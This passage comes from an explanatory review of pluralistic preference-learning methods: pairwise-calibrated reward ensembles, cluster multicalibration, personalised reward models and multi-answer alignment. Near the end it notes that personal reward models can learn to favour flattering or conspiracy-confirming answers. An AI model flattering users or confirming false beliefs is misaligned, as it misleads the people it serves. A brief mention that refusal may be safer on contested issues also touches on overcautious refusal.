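The researchers train the functions one at a time. The first learns from the vote shares, and each later one learns from the ensemble's remaining error. With the three annotators, the first function would rank A above B, which overstates A's support, so this error pushes the next function towards B. After adding each function, the researchers choose the weights again.

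They trained eight functions on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B, a small and long-outdated model. A single function that only picks a winner has a squared error of at least (1 − q)², where q is the share of annotators who vote with the majority. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error than this limit on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

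The limit is easy to beat when votes are close. Two functions with opposite rankings and equal weights predict an even split on every pair without having learned anything. Their squared error is (q − 0.5)², which is lower than the limit by 0.75 − q.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Votes per comparison | Average majority | Advantage of an even split over the single-function limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
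| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10, from reward models | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

Beating the limit on MultiPref is therefore weak evidence. The Reddit result is stronger evidence, because an even split would have done worse there. An ordinary reward model also predicts a probability for each pair, and those probabilities might be closer to the shares than the limit is.

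The functions learned different preferences. When the researchers had them rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, the rankings differed most on the three larger datasets. As an illustration, the researchers picked a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts. The answers that five functions ranked highest were all cautious but varied in length and emphasis. The researchers did not train a language model on each function, which a full version of the method would require.

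### What matching shares leaves out

A calibrated ensemble does not show which function suits which user. Halpern and colleagues suggest presenting or merging the answers of all the resulting models, choosing a model that fits a user's stated preferences, or picking one at random according to the weights. Random choice preserves variety, but it can serve individuals worse than a single model would. Suppose two of three annotators prefer A and the third prefers B. If everyone gets A, two thirds of them get their favourite. If each gets A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, the share who get their favourite falls to (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56%, on average.

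The shares also don't determine people's full rankings. Suppose half of users rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. An ensemble of two equally weighted models, one ranking the answers B, A, C and the other C, A, B, matches those shares perfectly. But the first model would give B, which is nobody's favourite, and neither would give A, which is the favourite of half the users. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical comparison of preference-learning methods, cites a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers.

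As in the hospital example, correct totals can hide errors about groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a model that swaps the shares for two equally large groups, giving 20% for the group at 80% and 80% for the group at 20%, but still gets the overall share of 50% right.

A split vote may not mean that people hold different views. If 60% of votes favour an answer, perhaps 60% of people always prefer it, or perhaps everyone is undecided and picks it 60% of the time. If asked twice, the same people would repeat their choice every time in the first case, but only 52% of the time in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous yes-or-no choices reveal only the overall preference. To distinguish such cases, a developer needs repeated votes from the same annotators and has to let them abstain.

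Like GLHF, pairwise calibration reproduces people's mistakes. If a tenth of annotators prefer a false answer, functions that together carry a tenth of the weight must also score it higher. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be unsuitable for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

### Groups that emerge from the data

Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2025), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, still use groups but define them from the data. They argue that demographic categories are only rough stand-ins for shared experience, and instead assume that the population is a mixture of a few types of people, or clusters, each with its own distribution of features. A person's features then give only the probability that they belong to each cluster. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, one of the paper's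 two measures divides the person's prediction error between the clusters in those proportions, and the other assigns all of it to the likelier cluster.

The obvious method is to find the clusters first and then calibrate the predictions within each one. Over T predictions, its total error grows as T^(2/3), and it works only if the clusters are far enough apart. Dai and colleagues instead build a list of clusterings that approximates every plausible one, and run a multicalibration algorithm on all the clusters at once. The total error then grows only as √T, even if the clusters overlap too much to tell apart. For a million predictions, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. (The T^(2/3) lower bound for sequential multicalibration still stands, because it adds up the errors at all scores, while Dai and colleagues count only the worst range of scores.)

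A developer can protect clusters without knowing exactly who belongs to them. But the features must follow the assumed kind of mixture, such as overlapping bell curves. The theory also assumes that, once the features are known, knowing a person's cluster doesn't help predict the outcome. If the outcome is which of two answers a user prefers, users with the same features but different tastes get the same prediction. The list of clusterings can also grow exponentially with the number of features, which would make this algorithm impractical for text embeddings with hundreds of numbers.

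### A reward function for each person

Personalised reward models try to learn what each user wants. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyses a common design in which user i's reward for answer a to prompt x is

Rᵢ(x, a) = λᵢ · φ(x, a).

Here φ is a list of J features that the model learns from everybody's choices, and λᵢ is a list of J weights for user i. If the features were detail and warmth, a user with weights of 1 and 0 would care only about detail. Each user's own choices then have to determine only J numbers instead of a whole reward model.

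The users must be diverse enough for the model to learn the features. If everyone in the data cares only about detail, the model can't learn from their choices which answers are warm. Kang's condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in the features that could change somebody's best answer. Covering all J directions is enough, and takes at least J users. Under this condition, the total loss from recommending the wrong answers eventually stops growing. Kang proves that without it, the loss keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for a broad class of learning methods.

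The case that diversity is sufficient is stronger than the case that it is necessary. Kang also assumes that each user's best answer beats the next best by a fixed margin, and that the set of possible models is closed and bounded. Under those assumptions, a model that recommends the wrong answers must predict noticeably different choices, so the data should eventually rule it out. However, Kang's theorem for fixed datasets reaches its fast rate without listing diversity as a condition.

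In a simulation with ten users and ten features, mistakes became rare after an early learning phase. But it ran for 400,000 comparisons, about 40,000 per user, which is far more than a real person would provide. Kang describes the evidence from actual language models as mixed. Some studies found that personalised methods did better, while others found that ordinary methods often matched or beat them.

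### Letting the user choose

A developer who can't predict what a user wants can offer several answers. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, measure how often a random user finds at least one of k answers as good as or better than a single answer from any competing model. They prove that a model can guarantee a rate of k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one answer, 67% for two, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

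The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player draws an answer from a lottery and wins if the user prefers that answer to all the others. If everyone uses the same lottery, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another lottery, so a rival facing k draws from the equilibrium lottery also wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No method can guarantee a lower rate in general, because if there are a great many possible answers and users rank them in random order, the rival's answer is as likely to be the user's favourite as any of the k answers on offer.

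Drawing more answers from an existing model may not help. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. Nash learning always gives A, so a second draw just repeats it. A rival that offers B then wins 40% of the time. Cai and Zheng's lottery for two draws gives A with a probability of about 55% and B with 45%, which limits any rival to winning at most 12% of the time. Showing A and B together would satisfy everyone, but training a model to choose whole sets of answers is harder because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the set.

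The user's choice replaces the group label, but the guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so the users who lose out could all belong to the same group. If k is below 20, a model could never show the favourite answer of a group that makes up 5% of users, and few people want to read 20 answers. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could choose for the user, based on their features and past interactions, but this would again require personal data. There is also no general guarantee that training will find the right lottery when k is greater than one.

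### Groups or individuals

The best argument for personalisation is that people in the same group often want different things. Halpern and colleagues note that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. The distortion bound in the previous section allows for this disagreement, but a model personalised to one person doesn't have to reconcile different people's preferences, so with enough data it could exceed any group guarantee. Personalisation also avoids assuming that someone shares the typical views of their age group or country. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to a demographic label by exaggerating differences that the data don't support.

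The main practical obstacle is that each person provides little data. If a user has made 20 choices between long and short answers, the estimate of how often they prefer long ones has a standard error of about 0.11. An average over 1,000 members of the user's group, with one choice each, has a standard error of less than 0.02. The group average is therefore usually the better guess for anyone whose true rate is within about 0.1 of it.

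A developer can combine the group's average with the user's own choices, so that a new user starts with the average and gradually gets a more personal model. If the true rates within a group typically vary by 0.1, the best weighted average puts 44% of the weight on the user's own choices after 20 of them, and 89% after 200. Wu and Bodhwani recommend similar pooling for small groups, provided that developers state its assumptions.

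Group labels can also reveal failures in models trained without them. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that lets the strength of preferences vary and does not use group labels. When the researchers tested ordinary preference training on a very small model, education groups with fewer comparisons tended to have worse results than average. They could see this only because the two datasets they used recorded the annotators' education.

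Privacy is a reason against detailed personalisation. A personal reward model records what someone likes and might reveal their politics, religion or health even if they never stated them. Group methods also need personal information, but a few broad attributes reveal less than a long history of choices. Pairwise calibration can use anonymous votes, but matching a user to one of the resulting models requires knowing something about that user.

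Personalisation can also reinforce preferences that harm the user or others. If someone always picks answers that flatter them or confirm a conspiracy theory, a personal reward model learns to favour such answers, with no ratings from other people to offset theirs. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because they worry about echo chambers and polarisation. A small ensemble can't follow each person's tastes closely, but it can still reward flattery if enough annotators like it. Developers therefore need separate limits on what a model may say, whether they train it for groups or for individuals.
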